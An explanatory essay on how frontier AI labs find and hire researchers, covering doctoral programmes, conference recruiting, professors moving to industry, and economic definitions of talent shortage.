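# How researchers for frontier AI are found and hired, and whether existing channels are enough

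## What is frontier AI research, and what would count as enough people?

Frontier AI research means building AI models at or near the best current level and finding out what they can do and how they fail. Most of it happens inside a few organisations, usually companies, called frontier labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the leaders, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms compete with them. Each lab finds and hires its own researchers, as do the universities, government institutes and nonprofits that study the same models from outside. Nobody plans the total number of researchers, and whether separate hiring produces enough of them depends a good deal on what "enough" means.

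### What the labs do and whom they hire

A lab starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Computers adjust those numbers over weeks or months to improve the network's predictions of text, code and images. Staff then train the network further on examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and can carry out long tasks. They test it for useful and dangerous abilities and decide whether to release it. Throughout, researchers run smaller experiments because a full training run costs too much to repeat.

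Anthropic spent more on computing than on staff in the first half of 2026, $8.9 billion compared with $3.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company's commitments to buy computing came to $637 billion. A badly chosen experiment wastes some of that money, which partly explains why labs prize research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

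Labs hire for five main kinds of work. Research scientists propose new methods and design experiments to test them. Research engineers turn ideas into code that runs on thousands of chips, though at most labs their role overlaps with that of the scientists. Infrastructure engineers keep the chips, networks and power supply working. Safety researchers try to make models behave as intended and to reduce the harm models could do, for instance by looking for deception or building monitors that catch misuse. Research managers recruit and decide which projects get people and computing time.

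Job listings give some idea of how varied the work is. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a service that tracks company job boards, counted 749 open posts across 33 teams at OpenAI in August 2026. The titles ranged from "Researcher, Alignment" to a software engineer for power management. Some of the listings were more than two years old, and one for safety training was more than three. FirstIn takes a long-open listing as a sign that the hiring bar is high, the pay is wrong or nobody is accepting offers. But a company may also leave one advertisement up and hire from it repeatedly, so a listing's age is poor evidence that a job has gone unfilled.

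The work in these jobs changed a great deal during 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's staff work in much the same way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked themselves. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would need half the working week just to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers had come to put more weight on autonomy and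 judgment, and less on technical specialism.

That shift shows in who gets hired. Junior posts fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hiring at the start of 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese financial news site's account of the same research, though the number of technical posts kept growing. About a third of machine-learning managers said in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI. Any estimate of how many researchers a lab needs therefore soon goes out of date, and it needs to be for a specific level of researcher.

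People reach these jobs through hiring channels, the regular routes by which employers notice and hire them. Doctoral programmes train students in research for several years, and labs recruit them when they finish or earlier. Professors join labs by taking leave, splitting their time or resigning. In a referral, an employee recommends someone they know. Labs also advertise posts that anyone can apply for. In a residency, a company pays and trains newcomers for a fixed term, then decides whom to keep based on how they did. A fellowship, at a company or a nonprofit, gives a researcher several months of funding and a mentor but doesn't promise a job. Rival labs hire each other's staff. In a reverse acqui-hire, a company hires a start-up's key people, and often licenses its technology, without buying the start-up.

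### From universities to companies

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images far better than earlier methods. The next year Google bought a start-up that had grown out of Hinton's lab, more for its people than for a product, and all three moved to the company. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, treat the sale as an early sign of a much wider movement of researchers from universities to companies. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, cut back his academic work to become the first director of Meta's AI research group, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud.

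Companies already employed 48% of AI researchers in the United States in 2001, and their share rose to 68% by 2019. The places where leading work could be done changed more sharply, because frontier research came to need specialised chips and huge datasets. Akcigit and colleagues point out that few universities can afford these fixed costs. Moves from universities to companies sped up around 2017, the year researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other.

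Today's labs were founded partly by people who left other labs. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI in 2015, and a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. Both companies started small. According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and OpenAI grew from 375 to 770.

The firmest current figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. EconoTimes reported from the filing that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, including lawyers and sales staff, on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Technical teams made up 56% of the company, down from 61%, according to *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's employment research by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Together,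 these figures suggest a technical staff of around 3,000. The number of researchers must be lower, since technical teams also build and maintain products.

Figures for the other labs are less complete. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, found from the company's accounts that OpenAI's British arm employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards. This shows what a lab will pay, but one country's payroll is a poor guide to the whole firm. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta publish headcounts for the entire group, which don't separate AI researchers from the far larger number of other employees.

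### Three meanings of "shortage"

Complaints about a lack of scientists, and doubts about whether they make sense, go back decades. In the 1950s, many Americans believed the country was short of scientists and engineers. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had three economists look into it. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked whether there was a shortage and in what sense one could exist.

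The simplest sense of "not enough people" is a vacancy shortage, in which employers want to hire more people than they can find at the pay they currently offer. In the textbook account, employers who can't fill posts offer more pay, which attracts more candidates and leads some employers to do without, until the gap closes.

But suppose demand never stops rising. Then pay chases a target that keeps moving away, and the vacancies persist for years while pay climbs. This is the dynamic shortage of Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, who applied the idea to the engineers and scientists of their day. The mathematics is in a companion paper, Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, and for a single occupation it comes down to one line. Let X be the shortage, the number of people employers want minus the number willing to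 work at current pay. Let demand grow by e people a year. Each extra dollar of pay shrinks the shortage by m people, because more apply and employers want fewer. Pay rises at a speed proportional to the shortage, k times X. The shortage then changes at the rate

dX/dt = e − mkX

If X starts at zero, it grows towards e/(mk) and levels off there, and it doesn't go away while demand keeps growing. Pay ends up rising by e/m a year.

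The constant k measures how quickly employers react. It may well be low, since a firm that offers new hires higher pay often has to give its existing staff raises too. A low k leads to a large, persistent shortage, but k drops out of the formula for long-run pay growth. Two occupations can therefore have identical pay rises while one has many vacancies and the other has hardly any, so an observer can't judge the size of a shortage from soaring salaries alone.

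Arrow's full model has many occupations whose workers can partly replace one another. When demand rises for some of them, pay rises in all of them. In Arrow's example, if theoretical mathematicians become expensive, employers can partly replace them with more computing, which raises the demand for electrical engineers.

A social shortage exists when fewer people do some kind of work than a stated social goal requires, whatever the state of the job market. Safety research is the field most often proposed as an example. A lab that funds a study of dangerous behaviour in models pays the whole cost, while rivals and the public share the benefit, so the lab may rationally want fewer such studies than everyone together would.

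A market can clear and still leave a social shortage. Suppose that 100 people can do a certain kind of safety research. At a salary of $400,000, the labs want to hire 60 of them, and exactly 60 are willing. The other 40 would rather teach or write trading software. Every post is filled and demand is steady, so there is no vacancy shortage or dynamic shortage. If a public inquiry then concludes that testing new models properly before release requires 90 such researchers, the country is 30 short, but vacancy counts would not show it.

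Suppose the government then guarantees 90 posts, whatever the salary, which creates 30 vacancies. Pay has to rise until 30 of the 40 come over, say to $550,000, and everyone gets the new rate. The yearly wage bill goes from $24 million to $49.5 million. Each additional researcher in effect costs $850,000 a year, of which $300,000 goes on raises for the 60 already doing the work. If there had been only 80 able people to begin with, no salary would have filled all 90 posts until somebody trained more.

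The weak point of any claim about a social shortage is the number of researchers required, which is 90 here. Vacancies can be counted, at least in principle, but a social requirement depends on a goal that people may not share and on an estimate of the labour needed to reach it. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could use the same reasoning to conclude that the labs have too many researchers working on more capable models. A claim of social shortage is worth considering when it includes the goal, the estimate and some account of who would pay.

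### Supply, matching and allocation

Even once "shortage" is defined, "there aren't enough researchers" can be an answer to three separate questions: whether enough able people exist (supply), whether employers find them (matching), and which employers get them (allocation).

In the invented example, supply is the 100 people. Suppose ten of them live far from any lab, have published little and know nobody in the field. They count towards supply, but no employer has heard of them, and a higher salary is unlikely to attract them if they never hear about it. Or suppose one rich lab hires ten people away from a government testing institute. The institute now has ten vacancies and will truthfully report that it can't get staff, even though the total number of safety researchers hasn't changed.

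People often confuse how researchers are distributed with how many there are, because an employer sees only its own vacancies. Anthropic's growth to 5,300 staff shows that one well-funded lab could hire many people, but not whether those recruits were new to the field or left other organizations short of staff. Akcigit and colleagues, who tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades, describe the move into industry as "a reallocation of scientific talent across organizational forms". A university department that has lost its best people may experience that reallocation as a shortage.

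These problems have different remedies. More doctoral places increase supply, but only after several years. Better search and fairer tests of ability improve matching. Higher pay at one employer mainly changes allocation, unless it also attracts people from other fields. Coordinated recruitment, in which several employers or a public body jointly find, assess or place candidates, would mostly affect matching and allocation. It could do little about a lack of able people unless it came with money for training.

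Over a longer period, the questions are hard to separate because hiring affects later supply. A lab that hires a professor this year gains one researcher, but the students that professor would have taught are missing from the supply five or six years later.

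## How do doctoral programmes supply the companies?

A doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years in the United States. The student joins a professor's research group, lives on a stipend, and learns research mostly by doing it. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) puts the stipend at about $40,000 a year. Companies like this arrangement because somebody else pays for the training and the results are public, so any employer can read a student's papers before hiring them.

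### From application to job offer

Computing departments in the United States and Canada received about 47,000 doctoral applications in 2025 and made about 6,000 offers, according to *Doctoral Programs*, a chapter of the Computing Research Association's yearly Taulbee Survey. About 3,100 students enrolled. Roughly one application in eight led to an offer, but a person's odds of getting one are better than that because most people apply to several departments.

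A new student needs an advisor, the professor who suggests problems, helps write the first papers and later recommends the student to employers. Students submit their papers mostly to conferences, which in computer science often carry more prestige than journals. Many also spend a few months as interns at a company, where they can use its computers and data, and the company can see how they work before offering them a job.

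Adila (2026), in *What I Learned from My Industry Job Search as a CS PhD*, describes one route from a doctorate to industry. After an internship ended in the first half of the fifth year, Adila had a "let's graduate" conversation with the advisor, applied for research scientist posts, went through several kinds of interview, received some rejections and chose between offers. Liu (2026), in *Notes on the Industry Job Search*, recalls knowing little about the process even while close friends were going through it, and finding it far more demanding than expected. A student whose advisor knows people at the labs presumably starts with an advantage. At least one lab, Anthropic, currently offers no internships, according to its hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*.

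Conferences let companies meet many students at once. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is one of the three leading AI conferences. According to Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor it, get a booth in return and often hold recruiting events. During CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference in Denver, Intel, Nvidia, ByteDance and Tencent booked restaurants and invited young researchers to dinner, according to 陈 (2026) in *年薪600万抢AI博士，读书不如“进厂炼丹”？*, a Chinese report on the competition for doctoral students. One student applied to more than thirty company dinners and got into three. An industry insider told 陈 that the aim was to secure the best people before they graduated and before their papers had all come out.

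### Where the graduates go

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu's study of what happens next covers the longest period. They collected papers from 89 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023 and matched the authors, by name and employer, to career profiles people post online. This gave them about 150,000 people with known degrees and jobs, just over half of whom had doctorates.

About 61% of those who finished a doctorate in 2005 were in academia three years later, compared with 47% of 2020 graduates. The share in tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%, while the share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%. The shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 departments, which suggests that companies weren't only hiring people whom universities didn't want.

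Pay is an obvious reason. Larry Birnbaum, a computer science professor at Northwestern University, told Sternlicht that corporate research posts can pay as much as five times a professor's salary, which averages $155,000. Birnbaum once tried to recruit a promising researcher whom Google also wanted, and Google arranged for the candidate to talk to its co-founder, Sergey Brin, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

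Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 288 new AI PhD graduates from American and Canadian universities who went into industry in 2024, and 145 who went into academia. In 2022 the numbers were 280 and 79. The yearly total, including a handful who went into government, had grown by 80, and academia accounted for 66 of that increase. Stanford HAI concluded that this challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities.

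That conclusion looks premature. The counts come from the Taulbee Survey, whose next edition shows a shift in the opposite direction. At the 63 departments that reported every year, academia's share of first jobs among all new computing doctorates from American universities fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while industry's rose from 55% to 61%. These figures cover all of computing, and the pattern for AI graduates may differ. The survey also lacks first-job data for 578 of the 2,093 people who earned American doctorates in 2025. Still, a swing of a few dozen people a year is weak evidence of a turning point, especially since some of those who start in academia are postdocs on short contracts and may join a company later.

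Graduates in China go to the same mix of companies, universities and research institutes. A well-known language-processing laboratory at Tsinghua University published the destinations of 14 graduates in 2026, and 陈 reported that four went to ByteDance, three to companies that grew out of the laboratory and one to DeepSeek. The other six stayed in universities or research institutes.

The number of new AI doctorates depends heavily on the definition used. The narrow count for 2024 is 442 graduates with a known job in industry, academia or government. Using a much wider definition that includes fields such as applied mathematics, Stanford HAI put the number of new American doctorates at about 6,000. On the narrow count, doctoral programmes produce too few graduates to staff the labs by themselves. Anthropic alone couldn't have filled the technical posts it has added since the end of 2024 by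 hiring every new AI doctoral graduate in North America.

Universities are awarding more computer science doctorates than ever, though this may not last. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 63 departments reported awarding 1,351 doctorates in the 2024–25 academic year, about 50% more than five years earlier. Their intake of new doctoral students then fell 15% in one year, to 1,446. The association expects this drop to lead to fewer doctorates in the early 2030s.

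Applications to the same departments rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, so lack of interest isn't the cause. The AAU, an association of research universities, blames uncertainty about federal funding for a 15% fall in doctoral admissions across all subjects at major American universities. Trouble with visas may also have contributed. A shortage of funded places limits supply by keeping out many people who want the training.

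### What one accepted paper is worth

Companies find doctoral students largely through their papers. In Miserocchi, Noray and Wu's data, each AI conference paper a student published before finishing a doctorate was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of a first job at one of the six companies, about 9% more than average. Papers in other areas of computing were associated with academic jobs instead.

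The correlation may not mean that papers lead to job offers. A student who hopes to work at Google may write AI papers for that reason, and an able student will tend to have both more papers and more offers. To isolate the effect of the paper, the researchers needed to compare pairs of similar people in which only one had a paper accepted at the conference.

ICLR publishes every submission, with the referees' scores and the final decision. Referees score papers from 1 to 10, and a 6 means "marginally accept". Most papers that average above 6.5 get in, and most below 5 don't. Between those scores, the decision depends a good deal on which editor handles the paper. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, tested this in 2014 by sending papers through a second review, and 60% of the accepted papers were rejected the second time.

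Miserocchi and colleagues studied authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, leaving out anyone who had worked at one of the six companies the year before. ICLR accepted the papers of 5,826 of them and rejected those of 11,963. Accepted papers typically scored 6.3 and rejected ones 4.0, and the accepted authors were more often students or postdocs. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore could not separate the value of a publication from the quality of the work.

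To deal with this, the researchers estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the paper's scores, the number of co-authors, and the author's age, gender, education, publications and past jobs. Each accepted author counted once. Each rejected author counted

p / (1 − p)

times. A rejected author with an 80% chance of acceptance therefore counts as four people, and one with a 10% chance as a ninth of a person. The researchers chose the estimates so that, after weighting, the average rejected author matched the average accepted author on all of these characteristics.

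They then compared how the two groups' careers changed, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (accepted after − accepted before) − (rejected after − rejected before)

Each term is the share of authors working at one of the six companies. Subtracting the change among rejected authors removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by students graduating or the companies expanding. This works if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without ICLR's decision.

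Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of working at one of the six companies by 2.9 percentage points in the following year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The average effect over the three years depended on where the author started.

| Author's position the year before | Effect of acceptance (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 4.4 | 1.5 |
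| Students and postdocs | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Other academics | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Staff of other companies | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The estimate for staff of other companies is less than about twice its standard error, which is too small to rule out chance with much confidence. The estimate for students and postdocs is firmer. Of every hundred with an accepted first paper, roughly six were at one of the big companies because of the acceptance. The effect grew from 1.8 percentage points in the year of the conference to 9.4 points three years later.

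The true effect may be somewhat smaller. Even after weighting, the accepted papers had average scores about 0.4 points higher than the rejected ones. The editors had also read the papers and the referees' comments, and may have spotted merits that the scores didn't reflect. The weights force the two groups' job histories to match in the three years before the conference, so that match isn't independent evidence that the method works. On the other hand, the researchers also tried pairing 1,263 accepted authors with 1,263 similar rejected ones. This method is cruder and throws away most of the data, so the results were noisier, but they were about the same size.

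If most of the effect is real, the companies are overlooking able people. Two students can write papers of nearly the same quality and leave with different job prospects because different editors handled them. More doctoral places wouldn't fix this. A company that read the rejected papers, which ICLR posts publicly, might find good candidates its rivals had missed.

Meetings at the conference itself probably also bring companies a few recruits. Within a year, accepted authors were 1.7 percentage points more likely than similar rejected ones to be working for a company that had sponsored that year's ICLR. Most of the longer-run gain went to the six companies, which sponsor the conference nearly every year and would attract published authors even without a booth. The smaller sponsors are more informative because they sponsor only in some years. Among students and postdocs, acceptance raised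 employment at that year's smaller sponsors by about one percentage point within a year, but did not raise it at companies that had sponsored only the year before or the year after.

Having a paper accepted mainly helped men get company jobs and women get tenure-track jobs. Among 2,354 male students and postdocs, acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six companies by 9.4 percentage points after three years and had no positive effect on tenure-track jobs. Among 728 women, any gain at the companies faded after the first year, but acceptance raised the chance of a tenure-track job by 4 points in the year of the conference and by about 7 points in the next two years. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may explain part of this difference. Women may also have preferred academic jobs or received fewer company offers, but career histories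 don't show which. Because companies generally pay more than universities, the pattern could widen the pay gap between men and women in computing.

### Papers the public doesn't get

When researchers move to the big companies, they publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers whose first move was to one of the six companies with those whose first move was to a tenure-track job, following both groups for five years before and after the move. Before moving, the researchers who went to companies published more than the other group, particularly in AI. Five years after the move, their yearly output had dropped by about 57% overall relative to the other group, with drops of 46% in AI and 65% in the rest of computing.

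From this the researchers estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and nearly 2,000 papers in other areas of computing are missing from the public record each year. They caution that the estimate may be too high if some people rushed out papers to impress recruiters before moving, or too low if others would have gone on to publish even more had they stayed.

When researchers who move to companies publish less, much of their work presumably continues inside the company. Those who moved even became more likely than the tenure-track group to write AI papers that rank in the most cited tenth. The loss of papers outside AI may matter more to the public, because it affects fields such as security and robotics, where outsiders need published work to check whether a company's systems are safe.

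These results describe frontier labs only indirectly. The six companies include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The data therefore count a student who joined Amazon to improve its product search as hired by a top company, but not one who joined OpenAI in 2021. The job data stop in 2023, before most of Anthropic's growth, and most of the AI papers are older than today's language models. The results are good evidence of how big technology companies recruited in the 2010s and early 2020s. They are also a reasonable guess about the labs of 2026, since those labs have hired from the same conferences, but the size of the effects could be quite different.

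### Do labs still want the doctorate?

About half of Anthropic's technical staff have doctorates, and about half had no machine learning experience before joining, according to the company's hiring page. The company also says that plenty of its staff never went to college, and it advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé. But it asked for a master's degree or a doctorate when advertising a post in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amazon and Google have advertised research scientist posts that require a graduate degree, with a preference for candidates who have publications.

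Some people at the labs now tell students not to finish their degrees. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop the o1 reasoning model, said in November 2026 that a promising student should drop out and join a lab now, as Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* (2026). Brown expects AI to keep advancing quickly over the next two years. He has hired people who left before their final undergraduate year, and they did exceptionally well.

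This is weak evidence about students in general. Brown works for a company that wants to hire them, and the people he describes had already impressed a frontier lab. Most students who drop out won't have an offer from OpenAI. Junior posts have also shrunk as a share of Anthropic's technical hiring, even as others urge students to hurry.

Job offers also tempt doctoral students to leave before they finish. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, told Sternlicht about a star student with no professional experience who quit the doctoral programme for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. 陈 reported that a recruiter in China advised students in one professor's group to give up their degrees and start work at once, and that more undergraduates there are hesitating to begin a doctorate.

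The pay of Tsinghua graduates suggests that companies still value a doctorate. Liu Zhiyuan, a professor in the university's language-processing laboratory, said that its doctoral graduates in large language models could earn more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) a year, while those with master's degrees could earn more than 1 million. The whole gap can't be attributed to the degree, since the students who stay on for a doctorate may have been stronger to begin with.

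This evidence doesn't show that labs are hiring a larger share of people without doctorates than they used to. Anthropic's "about half" is a single figure with no earlier one to compare it with, and the rest is a handful of cases. Companies seem to want proof that someone can do research, and a doctorate is one way to get it. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu found that publishing AI papers was also associated with moving to the six companies among people without doctorates. For most students, though, a university is still the easiest place to get an advisor, co-authors and several years to write those papers.

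Hiring students early doesn't necessarily add researchers. A lab that hires someone in the third year of a doctorate gets a researcher two or three years sooner, but there will be one fewer graduate to hire later. The total number of researchers grows only if the student would otherwise have left the field, or if early hiring draws in people who would never have started a doctorate.

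## Why do professors leave, and who trains the next researchers?

Hiring a doctoral student early gives a lab a researcher sooner, but hiring a professor also takes a teacher away from a university. A professor who takes leave can usually return to the post within a year or two. How much the departure harms the training of new researchers depends mostly on whether the professor comes back and, if not, on how soon someone else takes over the teaching.

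### Two decades of job records

Researchers who join companies write fewer papers, so anyone following careers through publications tends to lose track of them just as they leave academia. Akcigit and colleagues avoided this problem by using the pay records that American employers file for unemployment insurance, which cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs. To link these to Microsoft Academic Graph, an open database of academic papers, they first searched Census Bureau files for people with the author's name who lived within 50 miles of the institution listed on the paper. This often produced several candidates, so they then found the institution in the bureau's register of employers and kept the candidate who had held a job there within two years of the paper's publication.

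This worked for 63% of paper-author pairs, and 81% of papers had at least one matched author. It tends to fail for people who live far from the institution they list, and about 16% of authors in the database have a first or last name recorded as a single letter. The data cover 2001 to 2021, ending the year before ChatGPT came out.

The study also defines its categories broadly. "Academics" include doctoral students and part-time lecturers on a university's payroll, so a student who graduates and joins Google can count as leaving academia. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals. The rise in industry's share of AI researchers to 68% therefore doesn't measure how many professors resigned.

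The share of AI academics who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At that rate, a third of these younger academics would be gone within six years if nobody returned. *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) estimates from nearly seven million papers that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

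Pay for top AI researchers rose much faster in industry than in academia. In 2015 dollars, the best-paid 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the best-paid 1% in academia went from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew fivefold, from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. Across all scientific fields, the same gap grew by only 75%. The industry figures leave out unexercised share options and any gain in the value of shares already received, so the real gap is probably wider. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, but the field had also taken in more students and part-time lecturers, who earn less.

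Akcigit and colleagues studied what changes when people leave a university for industry by comparing them with people of the same age and field who changed universities. Both groups were willing to change jobs, so this comparison is fairer than one with people who never moved. The study covers moves between 2004 and 2018 and follows each person for three years before and after the move.

The results for pay come out as logarithms. A coefficient of 0.49 means that those who went to industry earned

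e^0.49 − 1 = 63%

more, relative to those who stayed in academia. Three years after the move they wrote about 65% fewer papers a year and produced more than six times as many patents, though from a low base. Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall in publishing from different data, so that part of the result looks solid. The 63% is harder to apply to professors, since some of the movers were presumably students taking their first proper job.

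### The departures of 2026

The evidence for departures since 2021 is mostly lists of names. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta in July 2026, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic the same month. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California took leave to join Google DeepMind in March. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, said faculty departures had risen sharply during the year.

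The labs now hire from fields other than computer science. *AI poaching*, a Washington Post article reprinted in Jewish World Review, reported that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had gone to OpenAI and that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had taken leave to work at AI companies. Jones teaches at Stanford's business school, where Andrew Hall is also away this year, and the school's dean, Sarah Soule, admitted she worried about losing faculty, as The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reported. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at Illinois who works on decision theory, went to Anthropic on leave and then decided to stay, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

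These names show how many fields the labs now draw on, but we can't estimate a rate of departure from them, because journalists write about well-known people at well-known universities and seldom about those who stay or come back. The best earlier count, Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), found that 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 left to found start-ups. Against that average, a handful of departures in the first seven months of 2026 wouldn't be unusual. Gonzalez may well be right that the pace has picked up, but confirming it would take a new count using the same rules.

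### Computing power, data and unreleased models

Professors who explain their moves often cite computing power. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to doing university research with graduate students who have little equipment. A machine learning professor without enough chips can still do theory or study small models, but can't find out how a large model behaves during training.

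AI labs attract economists partly because of their data. A lab can see what millions of people use its models for, which should help anyone studying how AI affects work. But Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May, told the Post that the kind of internal data companies share is less useful for predicting job losses than outsiders may assume.

Labs also have better models than anyone else. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, point out that lab staff use systems months ahead of the public ones, and that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. This reason to leave may grow stronger, because lacking the best AI assistants puts a professor behind in every kind of research, while a shortage of chips rules out only certain experiments.

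It is hard to tell how much of the movement is due to these things and how much to money. After 2017, the yearly rate at which young AI academics moved to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while their rate of moving to other employers stayed at 2.6%. The large firms had the chips and the data, as Akcigit and colleagues note, but they could also pay the most. People also have reason to cite research opportunities rather than salary when they talk to a reporter. A better test would be whether professors with access to a large public computer leave less often than similar colleagues without it.

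### Are companies using up their own future supply?

Suppose a professor supervises six doctoral students at a time and each takes six years to finish, so that one new researcher graduates each year. If the professor leaves for a company at 40 instead of retiring at 65, and nobody fills the post, 25 fewer researchers will be trained. The company gains one researcher but bears only a small part of the loss, because those 25 would have worked for many different employers. Companies that each have good reason to hire a professor can therefore, through their combined hiring, leave themselves with fewer researchers to recruit.

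But universities refill posts. If a replacement arrives after two years and teaches equally well, the loss is about two graduates rather than 25. However, the replacement is likely to be a young researcher whom companies also want. The argument is strongest if universities can't attract such people, or can attract only weaker ones.

Gofman and Jin provide the main evidence that students suffer when professors leave. They found that students from universities that lost AI professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. They think the most likely reason is that these students had learned less about AI. This is indirect evidence about the supply of researchers, because the study measured start-ups rather than research. The study also covers departures only up to 2018, when professors could more easily do leading work on their universities' own computers.

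Company hiring can affect who gets to start a doctorate. Naomi Saphra, about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, planned to judge applicants partly on whether they would soon leave for a company, according to The Information's *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students*. This is reasonable, since a student who quits in the second year takes the place of one who would have finished. But it could mean rejecting some of the strongest applicants because they seem likely to be hired away.

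Future researchers learn from published work as well as from teachers. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-received open model, and Jain had worked on ways to train small open models before joining DeepMind. Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley, told The Information that as people move to labs with closed models, the West will become less able to compete in open ones. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was trying to persuade academics to stay in open research, partly because the frontier companies now publish less.

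Chandar and Frazier worry that if most people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them, governments will have few independent experts to consult. This could happen even if the number of trained researchers kept rising, and an arrangement that suited every lab would not prevent it.

### Leaves, second jobs and more doctorates

Many of the professors who went to labs in 2026 are only on leave. Those who return may be better teachers for it. Gonzalez describes a healthy cycle in which academics bring technical experience and ideas from industry back to the classroom, but expects most colleagues now on leave to stay in industry, as Levinstein already has. In the older job records, about 70% of the AI researchers who left academia were still in industry within five years. A fair number may therefore have returned, but the figure includes graduating students who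 may never have wanted an academic career, so it is a poor guide to what tenured professors on leave will do. Even a temporary absence can leave a gap in teaching for as long as it lasts, because the university may be reluctant to hire a permanent replacement while the professor still holds the post.

Dual posts would be a better compromise, since the professor keeps teaching. Before ChatGPT, labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research group often let established academics keep a university appointment, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Some professors see no change since then, but Bari, of New York University, says the practice has declined because companies now offer millions of dollars for full-time work.

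The job records are not enough to settle this. They show that the share of AI academics with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and that the share of their earnings from side jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. These figures are probably too low, because the records leave out consulting fees. But the rise came before the period Bari is talking about, and a second job may take too few hours to resemble a shared appointment.

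The other reply is that the supply of researchers is growing anyway. Robbins, in *Universities would prefer not to*, treats the 22% rise in new AI doctorates between 2022 and 2024 as a sign that universities still have a substantial reserve of researchers. The rise counts against any claim that the departures up to 2018 emptied the universities.

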